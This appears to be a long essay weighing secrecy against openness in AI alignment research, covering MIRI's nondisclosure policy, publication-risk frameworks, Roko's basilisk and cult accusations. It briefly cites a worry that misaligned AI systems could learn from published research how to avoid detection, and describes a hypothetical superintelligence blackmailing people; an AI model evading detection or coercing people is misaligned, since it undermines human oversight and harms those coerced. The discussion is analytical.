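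Closed meetings can also include people from outside AI safety who disagree with its views. Golden Gate Institute chose guests with opposing views for The Curve, whose 2026 speakers included union leaders, two members of Congress and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The event was not open to the public, but a safety researcher who attended would have met more people inclined to disagree than on the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read.

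## The case for withholding research

An alignment organization that withholds its research gives up help from outsiders, so its defenders must show that it gains more in return. Nate Soares made the fullest case when he announced MIRI's policy in 2018. His arguments about speed and concentration could appeal even to someone who thinks alignment research poses no danger.

### Alignment insights that make AI more powerful

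MIRI was pursuing what Soares called "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled even the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can reason about it coherently because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

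Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why clearing up that confusion might be dangerous. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, so the user always knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory had much wider effects. The people who discovered modern machine learning relied on it heavily, though a programmer can build a system that recognizes cats without thinking much about it. Soares wanted to spread MIRI's insights as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but publishing insights like probability theory might help somebody build AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

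Soares doubted that researchers could tell which kind of insight they had, because the ideas that follow from an insight might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured "conservatism and delay".

Almost any work in mathematics or computer science could have unforeseen uses, and some of those uses might make AI safer. Soares therefore needs a further premise, that the unforeseen uses of alignment ideas will do more to speed up dangerous AI than to prevent it. There is some reason to believe this, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. But capabilities researchers also have plenty of their own ideas to try, and they ignore most of what they read. Soares himself observed that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction.

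There were also few known cases of interpretability research improving language models when Soares returned to the subject in *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* (2023). One person who replied knew of only two papers that had done so, both recent and from the same laboratory. They thought this could change, because trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and researchers may then look elsewhere for better ideas.

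Soares's 2023 position was less strict than MIRI's policy. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to producing insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stop the field from growing. But he expected the field to find serious capabilities improvements before it became good enough to matter for safety, and thought it would have to go private before it found them. In the meantime, he wanted researchers at different organizations to form a network and share findings freely within it, agreeing not to use them to build more powerful AI. He also thought it was much more important to keep outright capabilities research private.

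This is easier to defend than secrecy by default, but it requires researchers to notice that a result is dangerous before they publish it. Soares had argued in 2018 that researchers probably couldn't do this.

Another reader thought Soares pictured interpretability as a search for one big insight, when much of it is making tools. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. This reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. The size of that trade-off is a guess, but the distinction between insights and tools is useful, because software that nobody outside an organization uses will probably stay bad, whereas a theorem doesn't get worse when it is withheld.

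### Whom a publication helps

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether publishing a finding does more for people who want to misuse it or for people trying to stop them. Attackers benefit if they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Those who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Defenders also need the skill to apply what they learn, but the knowledge helps them little unless an effective fix exists and people can afford to adopt it.

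The answer therefore varies a great deal between fields. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet, so publishing the flaw usually improves security once the maker has had time to respond. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

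AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure mostly from computer security. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, it called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied too much on the comparison with computer security. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and a software update can't fix that weakness because people will still recognize each other by voice. Programs that detect AI output help somewhat, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security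 in a significant fraction of cases.

They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, arguing that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This supports Soares, because restraint achieves nothing if each group publishes because it expects another to.

The analysis fits the rest of his argument less well. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, and they left out benefits of publishing unrelated to security. Soares was worried about accidents, in which a well-intentioned laboratory builds a system it can't control. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users, and note that in such cases people can fix the technology itself.

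Keeping a centrifuge design from an enemy does almost no harm to the people who keep it secret. In alignment, however, the laboratory that might use an insight carelessly is often the one that would need it to make its systems safe, so withholding the insight prevents both uses.

Secrecy is most likely to help with ideas that the big laboratories would be slow to find themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publishing it helps even very capable readers. MIRI's secrecy made the most sense if its researchers were making such discoveries, but their research programme largely failed.

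### Keeping the option to publish later

Publication can't be undone, so withholding a result lets an organization decide later whether to publish it. Soares argued that MIRI would later be better able to judge which findings to develop further and whom to tell. Irreversibility also makes the unilateralist's curse relevant, since one person's disclosure is enough to end secrecy for everyone else.

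Delay has drawbacks too, as Soares acknowledged. Other people have less time to build on a late result, and may waste effort rediscovering it. Suppose, for illustration, that a result has a 90% chance of being useful and a 10% chance of being harmful, and that waiting would reveal which. Publishing immediately yields, on average, 90% of the possible benefit minus 10% of the possible harm. If waiting would lose half the benefit, it yields 45% of the benefit and none of the harm, so it is better only if the harm would be more than 4.5 times as large as the benefit. If waiting would lose only a tenth of the benefit, it is better if the harm would be more than 0.9 times as large.

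Good alignment research lowers the chance of human extinction, so the harm doesn't obviously pass either threshold, even for people who fear extinction. The stakes are about equally high on both sides, and anyone who defends delay has to argue that the harm is bigger.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will review the result later and learn something. MIRI set no date for a review, so this may not happen. If it doesn't, the organization will face the same choice with a less valuable result.

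*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a dissent posted in 2023, disputes that the option lasts. It argues from the proverb that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and concludes that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it. It calls sharing a secret among a chosen few "basically just a power play" and says anyone who learns of the secret should warn the government and then tell the world.

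This goes too far, since plenty of groups have kept secrets for years, and a few years may be all that alignment researchers need. The author concedes that a secret can last a long time without lasting forever. A later reviewer of the post reached the more moderate conclusion that one person can't tell whether society could reduce a danger if it knew about it, so a responsible disclosure process seems better than telling nobody or telling everyone.

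### Thinking more freely in private

Soares reported that MIRI's researchers flinched away from some ideas before fully forming them, because they knew an alignment insight might help capabilities and found it tiring to work out the consequences of each one. He thought the ideas they avoided could include most of the ones they were looking for. Researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely in MIRI's closed rooms and retreats.

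As a minor consideration, Soares added that people working in public think more than they realize about how their work will look. Early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or isolated, and many start-up founders say that working in secret helps them focus.

The evidence is what researchers, including Soares, said about their own thinking. MIRI did not publish a comparison of ideas from closed and open sessions, and a retreat differs from an ordinary week in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions. People may also feel more creative without producing anything better. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. The programme's failure leaves that prediction with little support, though it doesn't prove him wrong, because the problem may have been too hard.

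Working in private relieved researchers of a worry that MIRI's own caution had helped create. Soares wrote that MIRI encouraged a conservative security mindset, in which researchers treated many alignment insights as potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless". Researchers elsewhere who worry less about their own ideas might gain much less from working in private.

Even if the effect is real, it is a reason for privacy only while people are thinking. Scientists in most fields can talk freely in an office and still publish the finished paper.

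### Half-formed ideas and the time it takes to explain them

Soares argued that MIRI would do better to spend its time on research than on explaining work it only half understood. He compared this work to that of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects in the nineteenth century but could convey his understanding only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed it into a few equations, and Soares argued that most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations.

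He had found that people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why the institute was doing the research, which suggested to him that they weren't getting much out of the papers. He also knew of no academic venue in AI for a paper whose main result was that its authors had become less confused.

But Maxwell arrived at the equations by reading Faraday's work, as Soares himself says. If Faraday had kept his work private until he could express it elegantly, somebody else would have had to rediscover it. A half-formed idea that is useless to nearly everyone may still be worth publishing if one reader can finish it.

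Soares admitted that the policy would hurt collaboration with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". He also expected MIRI to have more trouble finding recruits, getting scientific feedback and raising money. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 because money was less scarce than before and other organizations were doing the outreach.

Saving time is a good reason not to write a polished paper, but it doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to post rough notes, which takes an afternoon. Forbidding that has to be justified by the danger of making the research public.

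### Secrecy in other professions

Many respectable people keep secrets. Companies protect their designs, doctors protect their patients' records, and some physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission before the Second World War. Shevlane and Dafoe rank the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as more secretive than locksmiths and influenza researchers, who are often more secretive than people looking for software flaws. Roughly speaking, secrecy increases as it gets harder to defend against what a published finding would make possible.

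The LessWrong user Random Developer makes a similar point about computer security in *Random Developer's Shortform* (2025). The usual rule is to tell the people who can fix a flaw, and to warn the public if they don't act in time. This works because somebody can fix the flaw. If nobody can, keeping quiet may be the responsible choice.

These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who takes secrecy alone as evidence of a cult. They answer the milder complaint of insularity less well, because most of these professions keep only some things secret and let outsiders check others. A drug company can keep its manufacturing process secret but has to show regulators its trial results, and a hospital has to account for patients' deaths even though it keeps their names private.

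In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes something similar for alignment, with four levels of disclosure so that researchers can protect dangerous details without hiding everything. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample was tiny, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. Still, the papers were published, so secrecy can't explain the lack of outside checks. Defenders of withholding could fairly argue that publication often brings less scrutiny than their critics assume.

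### The arguments in 2026

Soares conceded in 2018 that his worry about capabilities would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI. A new theory would then have little time to influence how people built AI, and would mainly help make existing systems safer. He didn't rely on this, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left. The point is stronger eight years later, at least for the kind of abstract theory MIRI was pursuing.

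AI systems have also shortened the time between reading an idea and using it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered it. Reproducing a result is easier than turning an idea into a better model, but this improvement suggests that many people who once couldn't have used a technical paper can now get an AI system to apply it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone has widened to include less skilled readers. At the top of the zone, strong groups with good AI systems are more likely to make a discovery without needing to read about it. So publishing an idea probably helps more people than it used to, while withholding it keeps it out of the best laboratories for less time.

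The case for leaving rough notes unpublished has weakened too. An AI system can read hundreds of confused pages and summarize the useful parts, which makes the notes more valuable to alignment researchers and to everyone else.

Good ideas contribute a lot to AI progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Better algorithms probably account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, according to *My picture of the present in AI*. Neither estimate shows how much of this algorithmic progress came from alignment research, and most of it presumably came from people trying to improve capabilities.

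People still defend caution for roughly Soares's reasons. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (November 2026), Cameron D. disputed a common excuse for posting ideas about capabilities, that researchers at the AI companies have already thought of them. Cameron D. argued that some questions have so many parts and possible approaches that even experts won't have tried everything. Economists had long thought about choice before prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, changed their field. That example shows that an outsider could contribute something important, but not that this happens often. Cameron D. admitted not knowing what to do about the conclusion.

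Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to restrict AI research. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. It cites as an example a single 2017 paper that made it practical to train today's language models. They guess that a ban would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations.

A treaty proposal from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), explains why limiting computer chips would not be enough. It uses an older estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to find clusters of chips 243 times smaller after five years. At the sixfold yearly rate estimated by Epoch AI, the clusters would be nearly 7,800 times smaller. Progress can also jump, as it did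 with the transformer, a design published in 2017 that by one estimate cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. The proposal calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and seeks to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible.

A ban like this would cover the companies doing most of the capabilities research, which one institute cannot do by withholding its own work. It would also make withholding compulsory and open the decision about what counts as dangerous to public debate. But it is aimed at work on more powerful AI, and governments would still have to decide what to do about an alignment paper that might, like probability theory, also help people build such systems.

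A different reason for care, that alignment might succeed and then serve the wrong people, has become more prominent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the AI safety non-profit LawZero, said in January 2026 that he was confident of finding a way to build AI without hidden goals. He warned in an interview reported by Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination", and said that LawZero's board would help decide how to share the work. *Position* (2026) warns that governments and companies could use alignment methods to control information, but rejects a halt to alignment research because badly aligned systems already hurt people. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* raises a newer worry, that misaligned AI systems could learn from published research how to avoid detection.

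Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis applies directly here because the concern is deliberate misuse, rather than the accidents Soares fears. Their analysis supports withholding a method if a censor or dictator could use it and the people under their control would have no defence.

Secrecy about AI models themselves may have the opposite effect from the one Soares intended. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton argued in November 2026 that the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release worsens the race between them. Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. If rivals respond to secrecy by assuming the worst and hurrying, a laboratory that hides its progress could speed up the race even if none of its ideas leak.

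## The case that secrecy makes a group cult-like

Defenders of withholding mostly ask what a dangerous idea would do if it spread, while critics worry more about what secrecy does to the group. The critics' best argument is about how such a group is organized, so it could be right even if everyone involved is honest and their fears about AI are reasonable.

If some knowledge is too dangerous for most people, those allowed to have it rank above those who aren't. People without it can't examine or refute claims based on it, so leaders can justify almost any decision with reasons they aren't allowed to reveal. Members get used to seeing others as people who might misuse what they learn, and they can dismiss an outsider's criticism because the outsider hasn't seen the secret evidence. A member who doubts a decision can't check the reason for it and risks losing access by pressing the point. The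 group's beliefs might be true, but members would probably keep them even if they were false.

### The rewards for claiming a dangerous idea

AI researcher Beren Millidge made a detailed version of this argument in 2023. Millidge had joined the alignment community largely convinced that secrecy was important, but turned against most of it after seeing how it worked in practice.

Someone who claims to have an idea too dangerous to share implies that they are clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to keep quiet. Colleagues can't check either claim, so they will admire the person just as much if the person has misjudged the idea or doesn't have one.

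Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can "short" an asset, or bet that its price will fall. When traders think a share is overpriced, such bets help to bring the price down. A sceptic who suspects that a secret idea is worthless can't do anything similar, because the idea is never made public.

Suppose a researcher gains one unit of standing when a claim to have a dangerous idea proves right and loses half a unit when it proves wrong. Making the claim then raises the researcher's expected standing only if it is more than one-third likely to be right. If nobody ever checks, the researcher gains the unit even if the claim is almost certainly wrong.

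Inside an organization, senior people see more of the secret material, and putting someone on a secret project shows that the leaders trust them. Millidge accepted that this would be fine if seniority matched the ability to judge hazards, but thought status usually mattered more.

All this can happen without bad intentions, but Millidge added that a cynical leader could use the same norms deliberately. Staff who are forbidden to discuss their work can't compare notes and notice a pattern of misconduct. A leader can demand obedience for a reason too hazardous to reveal, and can threaten to dismiss a whistleblower for leaking. The people with the most secrets often decide what counts as a secret, so someone accused of abusing the rules may be the one who interprets them.

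Millidge's evidence is personal observation, and the essay doesn't name an organization where leaders abused the norms in this way. Claiming a secret idea can also lower a person's standing, because in most fields someone who hints at a world-changing discovery they can't describe sounds like a crank. The claim brings prestige only among people who already think such discoveries are fairly common. People are more likely to think that in a small field where MIRI encouraged researchers to treat many insights as dangerous until proven harmless.

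### Roko's basilisk

The critics' standard example predates all the formal secrecy policies. On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published a post about a benevolent, superintelligent AI that would carry out what humanity would want on reflection, the kind Yudkowsky then hoped to see built. Such an AI could save lives every day, so the sooner it existed, the better. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about threats to human survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the post supposedly put the reader at risk.

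Roko's argument borrowed from Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which allows two agents to cooperate without communicating if each knows enough about how the other decides. Roko applied the same reasoning to threats. In the post, Roko objected to Yudkowsky's design and concluded that nobody should build an AI like that. Other users mostly rejected the argument, according to the Alignment Forum's reference page *Roko's basilisk*. They pointed out that once the AI existed, punishing people for past decisions would use up resources and achieve nothing.

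Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a reply written partly in capital letters. The sceptics' website RationalWiki, in a hostile article also called *Roko's basilisk*, records that he deleted the post and all its discussion within four hours. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky's deletion notice said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned further comments on the topic.

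The ban lasted more than five years, though users were discussing press coverage of the affair on LessWrong by 2014. Roko left the site, deleted everything else they had posted there, and later wrote that they wished they had never come across the ideas behind the post. Another member had promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% each time Yudkowsky censored something, and announced in *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours* that they had now done so, but Yudkowsky did not give in. According to RationalWiki, the member's method was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed.

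In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had never thought the argument was right. He had worried that someone might find a version that worked, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

What he wrote in 2010 partly supports this account. He hoped the post was wrong and doubted that anyone knew enough for such a threat to work. But he also told readers that these AIs could have a motive to carry out the blackmail only if people thought about them in enough detail. People understandably concluded that he believed something close to Roko's argument.

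One of Yudkowsky's own remarks supports the critics' case more than the ban does. While scolding Roko, he wrote that a person had to be "really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought". He was complaining about people who would rather sound intelligent than keep quiet, but he was also telling a forum whose members prized intelligence that having a dangerous thought was a sign of it. Millidge described the same incentive 13 years later.

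In the other remark, from 2014, Yudkowsky explained several reasons why the basilisk fails, then said he was holding back others in case his reasoning had a flaw. He thought that, in general, experts should never discuss such hazards, even to explain why a particular one doesn't work. Under this rule, an expert who found the mistake in a frightening argument would have to hide it from the people it frightened. Yudkowsky broke the rule in the same remark by explaining why the basilisk fails, and his explanation reassured some readers.

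The ban also misled outsiders. The deleted discussion included members' objections to Roko, so people who heard about the affair later couldn't easily see that anyone had objected. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and inferred from the censorship that members believed the argument ("Yes they really do believe that"). Members couldn't answer on their own forum, and RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

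The story has kept its appeal because it is short, strange and involves a forbidden idea. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* retells it for a general audience, and an academic article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats it as a kind of implicit religion. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blogger used it to discredit Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describing the basilisk as a "belief" that came from Yudkowsky's website.

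There is little evidence that many people held this belief. The Alignment Forum page found that writers who repeated the claim had cited nothing for it except the moderation. The page comes from Yudkowsky's community, but RationalWiki, which is hostile to him, also acknowledges that neither he nor LessWrong advocates the basilisk as true. RationalWiki does report that some people suffered serious distress, and Roko's regret sounds sincere. So a few people were probably frightened, and many more were embarrassed or annoyed.

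The basilisk supposedly harmed anyone who learned about it, unlike the research that MIRI and Conjecture later withheld. The episode is good evidence that a ban can protect a bad argument from public refutation, but weaker evidence about how those organizations treated their staff or their results.

### What outside critics and journalists infer from secrecy

Émile Torres spent about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, before deciding that it was dangerous. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) argued that marketing and brand management were crucial to the movement's success. The subtitle of Torres's Truthdig article *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* refers to two years spent "unmasking a well-funded Silicon Valley 'apocalypse cult'". "Unmasking" suggests that what the movement tells the public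 differs from what its members believe.

Brennan replied to Torres's wider critique in Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. "TESCREAL" is Torres's label for a group of futurist movements that includes rationalism and effective altruism. Brennan noted that the subject is personal for Torres, a former longtermist. That background gives Torres better knowledge than most outside critics have, and possibly more resentment. But most charities and campaigns manage their image to win people over. Torres's complaint is about candour, and it would apply even to a movement with no concept of information hazards.

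Journalists have made more of physical seclusion. In a New York Times article, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, Metz (2025) described Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, as a "temple" and a "gated complex". The newsletter The Nerd Reich then quoted the article under a more alarming headline, *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. A gate around an old hotel is very weak evidence of a cult, even if the hotel is called a compound. Eight days after Metz's article appeared, a critic who writes as ZMD challenged him about its religious framing in an on-the-record conversation, and published an edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*.

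Interest grew in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traced such warnings to a 25-year-old subculture whose friendships, marriages and feuds span the organizations now asking for the public's trust. According to the opening summary of a Chinese edition, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to the same core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The remedies it lists are compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision.

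This is a serious complaint about conflicts of interest, and it would still apply even if everyone in the circle published everything. The belief that alarms readers most is public. Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million views within a day, and Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it within hours.

The crudest version of the charge came a month later in an opinion newsletter. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claimed that people in the field hide what its centre is really like, and that everybody else working on AI safety is in effect "a smokescreen". If researchers with no connection to Berkeley count as part of the smokescreen, then no number of them could count against the claim. Critics object to secret knowledge for the same reason, that nobody can refute it. The article includes pictures of Yudkowsky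 meeting Senator Bernie Sanders and appearing in a Netflix documentary, so the field does not seem to be hiding him.

### What else a secretive group needs to resemble a cult

Hospitals and drug companies keep secrets without becoming cults, so secrecy alone doesn't make a group cult-like. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults, and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. His first examples were strongly held beliefs that differ from the mainstream and a charismatic leader. This may explain why secrecy looks worse in AI safety than in a hospital. Yudkowsky's readers already share unusual beliefs and many admire him, so secrecy gives them another trait that people associate with cults.

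Counting traits doesn't show which ones do damage, though. The critics' structural argument suggests that secrecy would be harmful when combined with four of them: rank that depends on access to secrets, no way to appeal, punishment for doubt, and no date for releasing anything.

Conjecture's policy partly fits the description of rank by access, because the chief executive was to know every secret. Defenders would answer that access followed from people's jobs, as it does in a bank or an army. Conjecture also wanted to hide who worked on secret projects from anyone who didn't need to know. If the rule worked, people would find it hard to show off, which would remove much of the prestige that worried Millidge. But it would also be harder for staff to tell each other what they had seen of a leader who was abusing the rules.

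Staff at MIRI and Conjecture had no stated right of appeal to anyone outside. Letting another person into the secret, the obvious objection to such appeals, adds only a modest risk by Conjecture's own leak arithmetic. If each person is 95% reliable, going from five people to six reduces the chance of keeping the secret from 77% to 74%. It seems reasonable to accept that risk so that someone independent can tell a chief executive when a secret isn't worth keeping.

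The evidence on whether doubters are punished is mixed. Conjecture threatened to dismiss people for leaking, not for disagreeing. In a 2014 LessWrong thread, *Todays xkcd*, users criticized Yudkowsky's handling of the basilisk at length. One called his approach "completely wrong headed". Another admitted having idealized him "to an unhealthy degree" and said the affair had made it easier to disagree with him.

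In the same thread, a user reported that several people had been removed from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, and that the ones the user knew of had all joined discussions of the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had banned everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only one target, though "a perfectly legitimate" one. One of the banned people asked what the stupid comment had been and whether they could rejoin.

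Defenders can fairly call this bad moderation. Losing a Facebook group does little harm to someone with a job and friends elsewhere. But the same secrecy rule is much harder to question when a person depends on the group for everything. Brennan found that many researchers at Leverage got their housing, meals, friendships, romances and therapy through the organization, and that some felt helpless after leaving.

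MIRI's lack of a release date is easier to defend, since nobody can predict when an insight's consequences will become clear. That is a good reason not to promise publication, but MIRI could still have promised to review each secret after, say, three years. Someone would then have had to justify continued secrecy to colleagues who might have changed their minds.

A group can also go badly wrong without secrecy. Most of the people Brennan interviewed mainly blamed their groups' beliefs, and said isolation had made things worse. The Zizians' ideas were on a public blog, and one person accused of a killing connected with the group seems to have had little contact with its leader beyond reading the blog. Brennan also reports that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and shows little interest in running a cult.

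The groups that stayed healthy usually had an outside measure of success, such as publishing a paper or building a product. MIRI's private research had less of this because few other people could see the ideas its staff were working on. Even so, Soares publicly reported in 2020 that the research had largely failed. A leader who valued secret knowledge mainly for its prestige would have had good reason to hide that failure.

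## The case for secrecy only under rules outsiders can check

Millidge described how secrecy rewards people for claiming to have dangerous ideas, but still thinks that someone who finds a way to train AI systems 100 times faster should generally keep quiet. A LessWrong user shared Millidge's essay under the title *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, then agreed to change the title after another user pointed out that Millidge objected only to overuse of the concept.

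This middle position accepts that people should withhold some information, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever withholds it and requires them to give reasons that others can examine. MIRI's 2018 rule put the burden on whoever wanted to publish. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological hazards, complain that calling "Info hazard!" ends a discussion by fiat, since the reasons for it might be hazardous too. They think it is worrying in itself if intelligent people can't explain why they are censoring something. The discussion may also move to a forum where nobody is careful.

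### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge would let researchers call an idea hazardous only if they had strong empirical evidence that it met four conditions:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. Machine learning researchers don't already know about it.
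4. It is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Suppose an engineer at an alignment organization finds a change to the training process that cuts the required computing power by two-thirds. The engineer has tried it on models of several sizes, including a very large one, and has found nothing like it in the literature. The change reveals nothing about how to control a model. It meets all four conditions, so the engineer should keep it private.

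Suppose a colleague thinks of a new kind of memory that might let AI systems plan further ahead. The colleague hasn't built it or looked for earlier versions, and suspects it would also help explain how models represent their goals. This idea wouldn't qualify for secrecy, because nobody knows whether it works or is new, and alignment researchers might need it. Millidge reports often hearing about a "super infohazardous" idea, then later learning what it was and recognizing it from the public literature, where it had been for years with mixed results.

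Researchers can't meet the second condition without running experiments, which people in alignment often look down on as capabilities work. Researchers also have little reason to search the literature for an idea they don't intend to pursue. AI systems have made both tasks much easier, so researchers have less excuse for skipping them in 2026. But a researcher who describes a secret to a commercial AI system is sharing it with the company that runs the system.

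The fourth condition would have made most of MIRI's private research public, because the research was about alignment. Millidge's test would release the insights Soares was most worried about, which resemble probability theory and help with everything.

An alignment researcher who replied to Millidge thought the second condition was too strict. The researcher argued that if today's AI systems are aeroplanes and the first transformative AI will be a rocket, then early rockets won't fly, and inventing rocket fuel won't improve an aeroplane. This researcher would instead ask whether capabilities researchers will find and publish the idea anyway before transformative AI arrives. If they will, it may make sense to work on something else, which is also a good choice if the idea is wrong.

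A test that demands evidence at scale will miss some important early ideas. But almost any untested idea might be the rocket fuel, and without the second condition people could again claim to have dangerous ideas, and nobody could refute the claim. How much the missed ideas matter depends on how often a small group has an idea that nobody else would have had for years.

People discussing *The problem with infohazards as a concept* disagreed about whether others would soon have matched the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. One participant said nobody else had been close to Shannon's central insight, that every communication channel has a capacity measurable in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. Another replied that computers had only just made error-correcting codes practical, so other engineers would soon have invented them without Shannon.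 The first participant contrasted Shannon's work with the transistor, also from Bell Labs, whose inventors had worried that an outside laboratory would beat them to the patent. Such a worry is a useful clue when deciding whether to withhold a result, because a researcher who expects rivals to publish first won't gain much time by keeping quiet.

### Open strategy and private technique

An essay on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, proposes the simpler rule of discussing strategy in public and keeping only dangerous technical details private. Its author argues that an attacker may need technical knowledge of just one weapon, while people trying to prevent disasters need a full list of the risks. If groups each keep a different risk secret, nobody can compare the risks and decide which deserves the most money.

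In AI, this would mean publishing forecasts, plans and arguments about danger while withholding things like the code for a faster training method. It would address much of the insularity charge, because outsiders could examine the reasons for a group's decisions, and a leader could no longer justify them with a secret strategic argument.

A biosecurity specialist replied that strategy and technique can't be cleanly separated, because sometimes the general idea is most of the danger. The specialist preferred to tell only the people who could do something about a threat, who in biosecurity are usually a small, known group of scientists and officials.

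The difficulty may be greater in AI. In a 2020 discussion of AI secrecy, one participant observed that the basic theory of nuclear weapons is fairly simple and building the hardware is hard, while in AI the hard part is knowing what to do. The contrast is weaker now that training the best models takes enormous numbers of chips, but a few sentences can still convey a new training method. The split therefore works well for questions about who is building what, and how fast, but badly for theoretical research like MIRI's, where the idea and the technique are often the same.

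### Who should write the rules

The 2020 discussion began when Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that individual researchers shouldn't have to work out for themselves what to publish. Organizations might have policies, but as far as Kosoy knew they didn't share or coordinate them. Kosoy wanted the alignment community to publicly debate and agree on guidelines, or at least on a reasonable range of policies. Kosoy expected these to favour publishing most results for now, since no single group was likely to build safe AGI alone. The case for secrecy would get stronger once one group had a real chance of doing so.

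A commenter objected that the community shouldn't draw up semi-public rules on what to hide from the public without consulting the wider machine learning field, whose work the rules would affect. Kosoy replied that the guidelines were for alignment researchers' own work, and that the wider field didn't share Kosoy's assumptions about the risks and mostly did harmful work. The rules were meant to keep information mainly from AI researchers, who worried Kosoy more than the public did.

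That is a good reason not to show capabilities researchers the secrets, but a weaker reason not to consult them about the rules. They can criticize a procedure for deciding what to withhold, or for how long, without learning what anyone has withheld. Kosoy did see a problem with more specific rules, because a good guide to which results are dangerous would have to say what today's AI systems still lack, and that list might itself be hazardous. Keeping the guide secret would make it much harder to debate.

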